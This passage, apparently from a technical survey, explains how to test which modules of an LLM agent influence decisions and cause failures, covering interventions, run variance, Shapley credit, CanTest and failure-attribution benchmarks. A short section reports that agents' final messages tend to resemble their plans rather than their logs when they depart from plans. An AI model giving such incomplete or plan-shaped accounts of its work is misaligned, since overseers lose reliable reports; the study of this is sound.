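Deleting a module can be a misleading test of its influence. Nothing used the memory module's output, but the module reset the shared random number generator, which changed the random choices of other modules. Deleting it would therefore change the agent's behaviour. A safer test lets the module run and replaces only its output.

The audit can't show how common such modules are, because it covered one main system and a single module from a second. The module from the second system measures how strongly the parts of a system act together. Its mathematics was sound, but a missing entry in a lookup table kept the running program from applying the module's own significance test, so it classified random noise as integrated. Language models produced all the verdicts by reading code, and nobody measured whether independent raters would agree. The experiments contradicted none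 of these verdicts, but 14 of the 25 modules had no experiment.

### Replacing one module's output

Reading an LLM agent's code is often not enough to tell whether a module influences the decision. In the parcel robot whose planner and executor share their context, the plan always reaches the executor's prompt, but the code can't show whether the model uses it. Finding out requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one module's input or output to see whether later behaviour changes.

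Suppose the planner writes: "A cart blocks corridor A. Corridor C is longer than corridor B. Take corridor B." The executor also has the map, and the robot drives through corridor B. A test of the plan's influence has five steps.

1. Choose the decision to test and define what counts as the same action. Here it is the choice of corridor.
2. Fix the input by restoring the exact messages, tool results and settings the executor had at that moment.
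3. Rerun the step many times without changing anything, to measure ordinary variation.
4. Replace only the plan, and rerun the step equally often with each replacement.
5. Compare how often the robot chooses corridor B.

| Replacement | Text the executor receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No plan | Whether the choice depends on having a plan |
| Shuffled | The same words in random order | Whether the plan's meaning matters when its length stays the same |
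| Opposite | "A cart blocks corridor A. Corridor B is longer than corridor C. Take corridor C." | Whether the plan can redirect the robot |

The result of the test can depend on how the tester defines "the same action". Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks and repeated each task ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly, so a tester who compared texts would find a "change" after almost every rerun. Variation in the arguments did not predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks, but the tester should still compare an argument such as the amount of a refund.

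Controlling the input is harder when copies of the plan exist elsewhere. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed runs of Llama 3.1 70B in a simulated household with and without the exchange in which the model had written its plan, and compared the model's internal states before each action. The difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, where 0 means that the states point in the same direction. This drop doesn't show that the model had stopped using the plan, because its later reasoning text can repeat parts of the plan, and that text remains in both versions. A tester should replace the plan before the executor's first step, or treat later copies the same way in every version.

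Deleting the plan also shortens the prompt and shifts the position of everything after it, and either change may affect the model. Testing with an empty plan alone can't separate these effects from the loss of the plan's content. Mehta and Datta call for controls such as filler text of equal length and shuffled plans.

Testing whether a module influences the decision requires actually rerunning the agent. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) instead estimates the effect of removing parts of an agent by recalculating scores from recorded runs. It acknowledges that this assumes the agent's later actions would stay the same, so the estimates probably understate the damage. For a module that is supposed to influence actions, that assumption settles in advance much of what the test is meant to find out.

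### Ordinary variation between runs

An unchanged agent's results vary from run to run, even when it is scored over hundreds of tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, testing each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

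*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how easily researchers could mistake such variation for a module's influence. The system ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and another module then writes a summary, which cannot affect the ranking. Yet when the researchers removed that module and reran the system on 624 patients, the share with the correct diagnosis in first place rose by 2.4 percentage points, because the ranking model produced different scores the second time. The paper recommends reporting how much the unchanged system's results vary between runs alongside any such comparison, and checking whether the removed module can affect the measured result.

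### Reading the result

Suppose the tester runs the robot's decision 100 times with each of three plans.

| Plan | Runs through corridor B | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | The choice is fairly stable, but 8% of runs differ without any intervention |
| Shuffled | 90 | The executor usually chooses B without a readable plan |
| Opposite | 35 | The executor uses the plan, and a different plan can change its choice |

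The 92 is the baseline. If the tester had rerun the step only once with a changed plan and the robot had taken corridor C, that would have been weak evidence, because the robot sometimes takes that corridor with the original plan too.

The shuffled plan lowers the count by two. With 100 runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +10 percentage points, so the test shows no clear effect but can't exclude a small one. The executor may have worked out the route from the map, or it may have taken B out of habit, like the coding agents that Liu and colleagues found following the standard plan without having received it. Either way, the explanation "the robot took B because the planner told it to" is doubtful, since the robot would probably have taken B without being told.

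The opposite plan lowers the number of runs in which the robot takes corridor B by 57 (interval roughly 46 to 68), so the plan affects what the executor does. The robot still took corridor B in 35 runs, so other information can outweigh the plan. The tester should also check what the robot did in the other 65 runs. If it mostly took corridor C, the plan guided it. If it mostly stopped and asked for help, the plan may have affected it only by contradicting the map.

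Together, the figures show that the planner can redirect the robot but made little difference to this decision, because its advice agreed with what the executor would have done without it. The decision trail can store the three counts beside the link from plan to action. The counts are stronger evidence of influence than the link, but they apply only to this situation and this version of the model.

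The number of reruns should depend on the smallest effect worth finding. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a *power analysis*, a calculation of how many runs a test needs to detect an effect of a given size. The tester needs about 175 runs with each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 82% at the usual 5% significance level. A 57-point drop would take far fewer runs to detect.

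### The same test on a robot's memory

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran a test of this kind on robots that need memory to choose correctly. In one task, a robot picks up a block and later has to return it to its original tray. At that point, the camera image is the same whichever tray the block came from. The researchers held this image fixed and gave the robot one of two histories.

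In a second task, which involved swapping two blocks, changing the history changed the robot's movement in all 24 pairs of tests, but the robot chose the same tray every time. Someone who measured only whether the output changed would have concluded that memory guided the choice. In the return task, the robot chose the correct tray 73% of the time, well above chance, but it was right with both histories and all three random seeds in only 20 of 64 pairs.

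The researchers also replaced the memory of two robot controllers in the middle of a run. When the replacement was a false history that pointed to the opposite tray, each controller went to that tray in all 48 of its runs. When the replacement was the robot's own history, 95 of 96 runs still succeeded, so replacing the memory did not by itself redirect the robots.

A tester who looks only at the next action can miss an influence that appears several steps later. In one set of runs, the robot's next movements after an early replacement favoured neither tray, but for each history, all 24 runs later went to the tray that history indicated.

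### Shapley values for modules

An intervention on one module doesn't show how to divide credit when several modules depend on one another. Shapley values do this by averaging what each module adds over every order in which a builder could upgrade the modules. Starting from a basic version of each module also avoids the problem of running an agent with no perception or no planner. For a set $N$ of $n$ modules, the Shapley value of module $i$ is

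$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$v(S)$ is the agent's success rate when the builder has upgraded exactly the modules in $S$. The bracketed term is the gain from upgrading $i$ as well, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the modules in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose an agent has a planner and an executor. It completes 20% of its tasks with neither upgraded, 30% with only the planner upgraded, 40% with only the executor upgraded, and 80% with both upgraded.

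| Order of upgrades | Gain from the planner | Gain from the executor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then executor | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Executor, then planner | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.60, the whole improvement from 0.20 to 0.80. Half of that improvement appears only when both upgrades are present, and the Shapley values split this half equally between the planner and the executor. Removing one upgrade at a time from the finished agent would instead give the planner 0.40 and the executor 0.50, a total of 0.90, which is more than the entire improvement.

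*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) calls the Shapley division fair because modules with equal effects get equal credit, a module with no effect gets none, and the credits add up to the total. A module's credit can be negative if the agent performs worse with it.

### CapaBench

CapaBench, an early benchmark of this kind, applied Shapley values to agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four modules. They then substituted a second model in every possible combination of modules, giving $2^4 = 16$ versions of the agent. They did this with nine models, all now old, on more than 1,500 tasks. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much the division of credit among the modules depends on the task.

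| Task | Success before | Success after | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Operating system commands | 1.0% | 60.8% | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Ticket ordering | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Modules also depended on one another. In algebra, upgrading only the planning module lowered success from 21.6% to 18.4%, so someone who tested that upgrade alone would have rejected it. Upgrading the action module as well raised success to 63.2%, and adding reasoning raised it to 78.0%.

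Reflection received little credit in any task. The researchers caution that success rates may be a poor measure of how well a model reflects, and that a model without outside help may not find the causes of its own errors.

The values also depend on the underlying model. Replacing Llama 3 8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo in a robot task preserved the order of 92% of model pairs for the reasoning module, but only 58% for the reflection module. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 50% of pairs.

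Choosing modules by their Shapley values did not reliably produce a better agent. In online shopping, the combination chosen this way reached 43.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best single model. In mathematics, the chosen combination reached 83.8%, but using Qwen2.5 32B for all four modules reached 86.6%. A module that helps a weak agent may help less when the other modules are strong. The method also scales poorly, because each additional module doubles the number of combinations, so an agent with ten modules would need 1,024 versions.

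### Credit from a single run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (July 2026) avoid the reruns by analysing the text of one run in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. An LLM traces each scored part of the answer back to the statements that support it and the agents that wrote them. A program then finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supported the answer and computes a *semantic Shapley value* from those groups.

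In their example, agent B supplies the key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer from B's original evidence. Agents A and D contribute background and a summary that the answer doesn't need. B and E are the smallest group sufficient to produce the answer, so each receives half the credit and the others receive none.

If A had supplied the same evidence as B, either A and E or B and E could have supported the answer. With $x_i = 1$ when agent $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the support for the answer is

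$$f = x_A x_E + x_B x_E - x_A x_B x_E$$

The last term prevents double counting when all three are present. The agents in each term share its coefficient equally, so E receives $\frac12 + \frac12 - \frac13 = \frac23$, while A and B each receive $\frac12 - \frac13 = \frac16$. Removing A or B alone would not change the answer, so a test that removed one agent at a time would credit neither.

On 50 medical questions with three agents, the method needed an average of 13.7 model calls per question, 85.7% fewer than the 95.9 needed for the full Shapley calculation. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.814 with the full calculation's ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical. Removing one agent at a time produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.575. But the agents in this test worked independently on separate parts of each question, which makes it unusually easy to divide credit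 among them.

The method depends on how the LLM interprets the run. Jiang and colleagues report that the LLM sometimes missed that either of two agents would have been enough, or gave credit for something that lowered the score. They also found that some agents with little semantic contribution could still make the whole system fail when corrupted, so a low value doesn't prove that a module is harmless.

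The parcel robot illustrates a more basic limit: its log doesn't show whether the plan influenced its route. The plan recommends corridor B and the robot takes it, so an LLM reading the log would probably credit the planner. Only reruns with a shuffled plan show that the robot would usually have taken corridor B anyway.

### Average success and a single decision

Even an exact Shapley value for success describes a set of tasks and may fit none of them. The success rates in the example with the planner and executor could come from these ten tasks:

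| Number of tasks | When the agent succeeds | Planner's share in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always | 0 |
| 1 | Only with the better planner | 1 |
| 2 | Only with the better executor | 0 |
| 3 | Only with both | 0.5 |
| 2 | Never | 0 |

The planner's shares add up to 2.5 over the ten tasks, an average of 0.25, but its share is not 0.25 in any of them. A user who asks about a task that always succeeds would get a false answer from the average, because the better planner made no difference there.

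Success is also a different outcome from the choice a user asks about. If corridors B and C both get the parcel to room 12 on time, the planner could determine the route in every run and still have a Shapley value of zero for success. To explain the choice of corridor, a tester can define $v(S)$ as the probability of choosing B in that situation. To obtain such values, Yang, Mallick and colleagues describe replaying the recorded run up to the missing agent's first turn, then letting the remaining agents continue live while a neutral output replaces the missing agent's. They have not tested this in experiments, and they point out that a single credit per agent does not show which of its messages mattered.

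Measuring the planner's credit for the right decision can hide how the planner affects that decision. With everything else unchanged, replacing the shuffled plan with the real one raises the probability of corridor B from 0.90 to 0.92, a gain of only 0.02. A planner that the executor ignored would score about the same. Only the test with the opposite plan, where the result was 35 runs out of 100, distinguishes this planner from an ignored one.

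## Finding the module that caused a failure

When an agent fails, its developer needs to know which module to repair. The last visible error is often misleading, because a planner that works correctly can still produce a bad plan from a false observation. One useful intervention is to correct a single module's output and rerun the agent. If the agent then succeeds, that output may have caused the failure.

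### A procedure for one failed run

Suppose the parcel robot sets out for room 12 but stops outside room 32. A developer can trace the failure in five steps.

1. Confirm that the agent was at fault.
2. Check each module's output with an oracle, given the input that the module received.
3. Set aside errors that the agent later repaired.
4. Replace each remaining wrong output with the right one, separately, and rerun the agent from that point several times.
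5. Attribute the failure to the earliest error whose correction rescues the run, then repair that module and rerun the whole task.

| Step | Module | Output | Oracle's verdict | Run after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Perception | Corridor A is clear | Wrong: a cart blocks it | Still ends at room 32 |
| 3 | Perception | A cart blocks corridor A | Right | – |
| 5 | Perception | The sign for room 12 points left | Wrong: it points right | Reaches room 12 |
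| 6 | Planning | Turn left, stop at the third door | Right, given the sign as read | – |
| 9 | Execution | Stops at the third door, room 32 | Right, given the plan | – |

The robot repaired its first error at step 3, so the misread sign at step 5 caused the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from October 2026, calls such an error *decisive* because correcting it would make the run succeed. The paper distinguishes it from the final symptom, which here is the stop at room 32.

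A different plan at step 6 would also have taken the robot to room 12, but the planner had no information that cast doubt on the sign. *CoLFA* (2026) instructs its LLM judge to assess each action against the information available at that step and to ignore errors that the agent later corrected. But a corrected error can still cause a failure. If backing out of corridor A had made the parcel late, the delivery would have succeeded without the error at step 2. The developer should therefore rerun the agent before dismissing an error that used up time or money.

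A run may fail because the task or the test is wrong, so it is important to confirm that the agent was at fault. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) assign each failure to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader that scored the result. They gave an LLM judge 50 failed runs, some of which had failed because of defects in the benchmark. The judge found 5% of these defects in one pass, and 50% after being told to keep searching.

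### CanTest

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of procedure for agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. Their system, CanTest, divides an agent into perception, memory, planning and decision modules, the last of which chooses the next movement. A run fails if the agent stops too far from its target or exceeds the step limit.

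Each module has an oracle that computes an error score at every time step $t$. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, the scores are

$$\epsilon_t^{\text{perception}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(d_n - \text{IoU}_n\bigr), \qquad \epsilon_t^{\text{memory}} = 1 - \text{sim}(M_t, H_t)$$

$$\epsilon_t^{\text{planning}} = 1 - \text{nDTW}(P_t, G_t), \qquad \epsilon_t^{\text{decision}} = 1 - \text{match}(D_t, D_t^{\text{plan}})$$

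For perception, $N$ is the number of detected objects and $d_n$ is an LLM's rating of the distance in meaning between the agent's label and the expected one. "Sofa" and "couch" have a distance of 0, while "bed" and "microwave" have a distance of 0.9. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the agent's box around the object and the expected box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Perfect perception scores −1, and a wrong label with a misplaced box scores close to 1.

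The memory oracle uses an LLM to compare the agent's description of its past, $M_t$, with the correct annotations from earlier steps, $H_t$. The planning oracle compares the planned route $P_t$ with a near-optimal route $G_t$ using normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which measures how closely two paths agree in position and order and equals 1 for identical paths. The decision oracle checks whether the agent's movement $D_t$ matches the next movement in its own plan, so it records a decision error even when the agent is right to depart from a bad plan.

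These scores are continuous, so CanTest needs a threshold for what counts as an error, but the paper gives no values. A low threshold would produce many candidate errors, and a high one could miss the cause.

CanTest then tests each detected error. It keeps the run unchanged up to time $t$, replaces the module's output with the oracle's, and lets the agent continue. If the new run succeeds, the error is *failure-inducing*. Let $\tau^{(C,t)}$ be the run after correcting module $C$ at time $t$. CanTest attributes the failure to

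$$(C^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(C,t)} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tau^{(C,t)} \text{ succeeds}$$

This formula selects the earliest time step but doesn't choose between modules within that step. If the agent misreads a room and plans a bad route in the same time step, correcting either output may make the run succeed. A builder can then choose the module that ran first, which here is perception.

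The paper gives an example of a failure in each module. One agent stood in front of the mirror it was looking for, failed to recognise it and walked away (perception). Another had to go from one bedroom to a second, but forgot that it had already done so and left the second bedroom (memory). A third planned such a long route that it ran out of steps (planning), and a fourth departed from its planned route (decision). Each diagnosis suggests a different repair. For the missed mirror, Chen and colleagues propose combining what the agent sees over several adjacent steps.

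### What the repair rates measure

To check the oracles, Chen and colleagues took three navigation agents, replaced the faulty module's output in each failed case, and counted how many cases then succeeded.

| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84.35% | 81.30% | 87.05% | 95.13% |
| MGDM | 83.53% | 82.35% | 86.41% | 94.90% |
| Mem2Ego | 85.83% | 83.64% | 89.71% | 96.69% |

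CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error has already made the run succeed. Repeating the correction should therefore work in every case, so these rates, which Chen and colleagues read as evidence that the oracles are accurate, may mostly measure how repeatable the corrections are. A more independent check would be to plant a known error in one module of a successful run and see whether CanTest finds it.

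The number of failures per module also can't show which module fails most often in ordinary use. CanTest generates its own test instructions and gives less weight to modules that already have many failures, so that it tests all four. This helps it find different kinds of failure but also makes the totals more even.

### Two causes, or no known right answer

CanTest attributes each failure to a single module, which can be misleading when there are several errors. Suppose the robot picks up the wrong parcel and later takes it to the wrong room. If only one error is corrected, the delivery still fails. Neither error is failure-inducing by CanTest's definition, so CanTest finds no cause, even though both need repair.

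In another run, a memory error delays a delivery by three minutes and a later planning error delays it by four more. The delivery fails if it is more than five minutes late, so correcting either error would prevent the failure. CanTest would attribute the failure to memory because that error came first, although the planning error caused the longer delay.

A tester can handle both cases by correcting errors in combination. Ten detected errors form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in total, so it is usually practical to test every pair but not every combination. Shapley values can then divide the credit for fixing the failure among the corrected errors.

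Rerunning the agent only once per correction can also make a harmless error look like the cause of the failure. If an unchanged agent would succeed in 30% of reruns, correcting an irrelevant error will appear to fix the run 30% of the time. With ten irrelevant errors, the chance that at least one looks like the cause is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. The tester therefore needs a baseline success rate from reruns without a correction.

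CanTest's other major assumption is that the right output is known. Its route expert has a map of the whole building, which the agent lacks, so a planner can score badly for sensibly exploring an unknown corridor. A planner can also score badly for picking a different route of equal length. The expected labels for perception come from another image model, which can also be wrong.

Reruns are also harder to interpret when they use privileged knowledge. Giving the agent a near-optimal route may get it to its target even if the original problem was poor perception. Success in the rerun shows that better planning would have been enough, but it doesn't show that the planner did poorly with the information it had.

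Chen and colleagues suggest that, outside a simulator, one could use people's labels for important objects or find the shortest path on a reconstructed map. Many office tasks have no single right output to compute. Huo and colleagues point out that one request can have several acceptable answers, and that what is acceptable may depend on the user's role. In the dental errand, whether the planner should have booked Thursday or asked the user first depends on what the user would have wanted.

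### Feature attribution compared with trace rubrics

Without such oracles, a developer can ask an LLM to read each trace and flag suspicious behaviour. Chaduvula and colleagues compared this approach with feature attribution. Attribution worked well on the job advertisement classifier. When the researchers perturbed the data, the ranking of influential words stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86 for the simpler of two models.

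The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each trace without being told the outcome and checked it against six *rubrics*, or behavioural criteria. In the airline tasks, failure was most strongly associated with violations of the state-tracking rubric, which requires the agent to keep a consistent record of details such as the passenger's booking.

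| | State-tracking violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Failed runs | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Success rate | 37.5% | 73.5% | 62.0% |

Violations occurred in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. The paper reports only fractions, but they match counts of 10 in 19 failed runs and 6 in 31 successful ones. Another table in the paper, however, reports 28 successes and 22 failures. If three runs counted here as successes were really failures, the ratio would be between 2.1 and 5.5, depending on how many of the three had a violation.

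The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference. But the paper tested six rubrics on these runs, and a simple correction for that, multiplying the p-value by six, gives 0.16. State tracking is a plausible cause of the failures, but the evidence for this is fairly weak.

The AssistantBench results are even weaker evidence, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged a poor choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failed runs and in neither successful one, which the paper reports as an infinite ratio. If tool choice had nothing to do with success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

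Chaduvula and colleagues write in their abstract that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%", but their study can't establish that it reduces success at all. Harder bookings may cause both more confusion and more failures, and a state-tracking violation can result from an earlier mistake. The judge may also have looked harder for problems in traces that showed the agent was failing. They acknowledge that their method mainly supports correlational conclusions.

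Another of their rubrics shows why these figures should not be read as causal. Airline runs flagged for incorrect tool use succeeded more often (70.0%) than runs without the flag (56.7%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag captures minor errors that the agent recovers from, perhaps while attempting more complex tool use.

To apply feature attribution to the same runs, they scored each airline trace yes or no on six rubrics and trained a small model to predict success from those scores. They then used SHAP to rank the rubrics by their influence on the model's predictions. Alignment with the user's intent ranked first and state tracking second. This ranking describes the prediction model across all 50 runs, so a developer can't use it to find what went wrong in one of them.

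The rubric flags are more useful for debugging because each one identifies a problem in a particular run. But the study doesn't compare the flags with human labels of where the runs failed, so it doesn't show how often the judge was right. A flag also doesn't establish what caused a failure, since the judge flagged poor error recovery in 68% of the successful airline runs.

### Finding the step from the trace alone

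Other researchers have measured how often a program can find the decisive step by reading the trace, without rerunning anything. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures. *Step accuracy* is the probability of naming the right step. *Agent accuracy* is the probability of naming the right agent, which is easier than naming the step when an agent acts many times.

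The Who&When benchmark (2025) established this task, using failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method tested at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%; some methods did worse than guessing.

Three methods from September to November 2026 do better, but still not well enough to trust without a check. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) turns the trace into a graph and has an LLM check it for specific kinds of failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) scores each step using a language model's internal states. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li et al., 2026) trains a simple model to rank the steps of a run by their wording.

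| Step accuracy | Who&When, short runs | Who&When, long runs | TraceElephant | Who&When Pro (planted errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 36.5% | 25.9% | – | – |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% and 42.6% (two agent systems) | – |
| Duan and colleagues | 37.5% | – | 27.1% | 90.9% |

These are each method's best results without access to the task's correct answer. The papers divided the data differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. Short runs have at most ten steps, and long runs average 52.

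Bi and colleagues also report 77.78% on the short runs, but for this figure they count an answer as correct if it is within three steps of the right one. In a ten-step run, as many as seven of the steps can count as correct.

The highest figure in the table comes from artificial failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of Who&When Pro planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives much more reliable labels than a person's judgement, but planted errors may be easier to recognise. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words, their method still found 86.75% of the planted errors, so it may rely partly on how planted errors are written. Its overall accuracy on agent frameworks it had not been trained on was 49.03%, slightly below the 49.38% from always choosing the last step.

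Results for agents have the same limitation. Duan and colleagues identified the agent at fault in 85.14% of cases with planted errors, averaged over frameworks. That figure is hard to compare with the 53.5% from 2025. Bi and colleagues chose not to report agent accuracy because always guessing the agent that acts most often can produce a high score.

These methods are more useful for making a shortlist. On the short Who&When runs, the three steps ranked highest by Duan and colleagues' method included the labelled step 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for three random steps. A developer can correct and rerun those three steps first.

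### Following errors back through a graph

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain why later steps attract suspicion. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover looked more like errors than the click did. Their method therefore adds some of the suspicion about later steps to the earlier steps they depend on:

$$B_i = \frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\, S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}, \qquad \tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

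$S_i$ is the initial suspicion score of step $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ measures how much attention a language model gives to step $i$ when it processes step $t$. Suppose an agent enters a wrong date (score 0.5), opens a page (0.1) and receives an error message (0.6). The second step depends only on the first, and the third depends on the first with weight 0.9 and on the second with weight 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the three scores become 0.70, 0.46 and 0.60, so the wrong date now scores higher than the error message.

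On the short runs, this adjustment raised step accuracy from 39.15% to 47.62%. But the attention weights can come from a different model than the one that ran the agent. In that case, they show which steps a reader would see as related, and the agent may have used different information.

*DeFA* (2026) builds a graph of how the failure spread and has an LLM choose one of its steps as the cause. For each candidate step, the LLM predicts whether a correct alternative was possible and whether it would have led to success. CanTest tests the same thing by rerunning the agent. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting wrong count. The LLM chose step 16, which matches the human label.

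A builder whose agent records dependency links can give such a method those links as a starting graph. For example, if the comparison at step 16 has a recorded link to the table at step 12, the LLM doesn't have to infer that connection from the text.

### Reading more of a long record

An LLM can also miss the cause because it stops reading too early. Raj and colleagues collected the records of 50 failed runs, which included the agent's steps, logs, settings and test results. The median record was 286,000 tokens long. They let an LLM judge search these files, then told it three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. With Claude Opus 4.8, this raised the F1 score from 0.471 to 0.608, while just asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479.

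Telling GPT-5.5 to reconsider worked as well as telling it to keep searching, and both instructions raised its score from 0.356 to 0.569. On the short Who&When runs, however, telling it to keep searching lowered its score from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had probably read everything already, so pushing it to find something new led it to abandon correct answers.

These experiments changed how much of the record the judge read. They don't show how much a fuller record would help, which a builder needs to know when deciding what to log. TraceElephant could help answer this because it stores the context each agent saw at every step, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues discarded that context to give TraceElephant's runs the same form as those in Who&When.

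Once the faulty step has been identified, classifying the error from that step alone can be more accurate than using the whole trace. Duan and colleagues compared the two and got the agent, step and error type all right in 77.47% of cases using only the step their method had selected, and in 69.28% using the whole trace. The whole trace also contains reactions to the error, which can look like errors of a different type.

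### When several steps are equally good answers

Human experts disagree about the decisive step too. Experienced developers labeled the failures in TraceElephant, which was introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Their initial agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show the original disagreement.

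Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the step that caused a failure. Bi and colleagues note that a failure can begin at one step, become visible at another and settle the outcome at a third. Who&When usually labels the first mistake, but the method of Bi and colleagues picks the error that best explains the bad result. With GPT-5.1, many of the method's answers that were marked wrong were later steps in the same chain of events. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the step where the run first went off course from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

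Suppose the user in the dental errand wanted the first free afternoon and would have preferred Wednesday. At least four steps could have caused the failure.

| Question | Step |
|---|---|
| Where did the error begin? | A year earlier, memory stored "User teaches on Wednesdays" without "this term" |
| Where could the agent have caught it? | Planning relied on the old note without asking the user |
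| Where did it change something outside the agent? | Execution booked Thursday |
| Where did it become visible? | Communication told the user about Thursday |

The agent made the earliest error when it stored the note in another run a year before, so that error isn't in the trace of the failed run. An automated method that reads only the failed run would have to choose a later step. If somebody had labelled the memory write as the correct answer, the method would score zero, however sensible its choice.

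*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes that methods return a set of plausible steps, with a reason for each. A developer can add how often each correction makes the run succeed. Suppose correcting the note works in 97 of 100 reruns and asking the user works in 95. That difference is too small to favour either repair, so the developer can compare their side effects. Asking about every old note would interrupt the user more often, but it would also catch notes that were accurate when stored and have since gone out of date.

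## Turning the trail into an explanation for people

The trail of the flight rebooking run contains the answer to the finance department's question about the €310 fare. Few people in the department could find it, because they would have to combine a payment, a plan record, a search result and a two-week-old message. Before a trail can serve as an explanation, somebody has to select the relevant entries and put them into words.

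### Long logs and short reports

The agent makes one such selection when it writes its final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measured how much these messages cover in 5,851 sessions with coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of its session's actions.

A message must omit some actions to be shorter than the log, but the choice of what to include was not neutral. When an agent kept to its plan, the order of events in its message tended to match the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its message resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55). The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that particular claims in the messages were false.

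The selection depends on the reader. Users need to know about the choices an agent made on their behalf. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dropping incomplete records from a data set, which may be reasonable but changes the population the results describe.

Operators need to know which agent did what and where to step in. For *XAGEN*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who work with multi-agent systems, mostly developers. The practitioners asked for a clear view of each agent's task, inputs and outputs, for failures traced to a particular agent, and for checks on intermediate results. One of them sometimes waited ten minutes for a run to finish just to check a fix.

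An auditor needs to know which rules the run followed or broke and which ones the log can't decide.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a standard bundle called the *Minimal Explanation Packet*. It contains an explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of how reliable it is. In their example, an agent books a flight. The explanation links the agent's reasoning steps to its actions. The evidence includes the user's request, the tool calls with their results, and changes to memory or the plan. The reliability signals are rubric flags from an LLM judge and checks that a replay gives consistent results.

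The same trail can supply a different packet for each reader of the rebooking run.

| Part | Traveller | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
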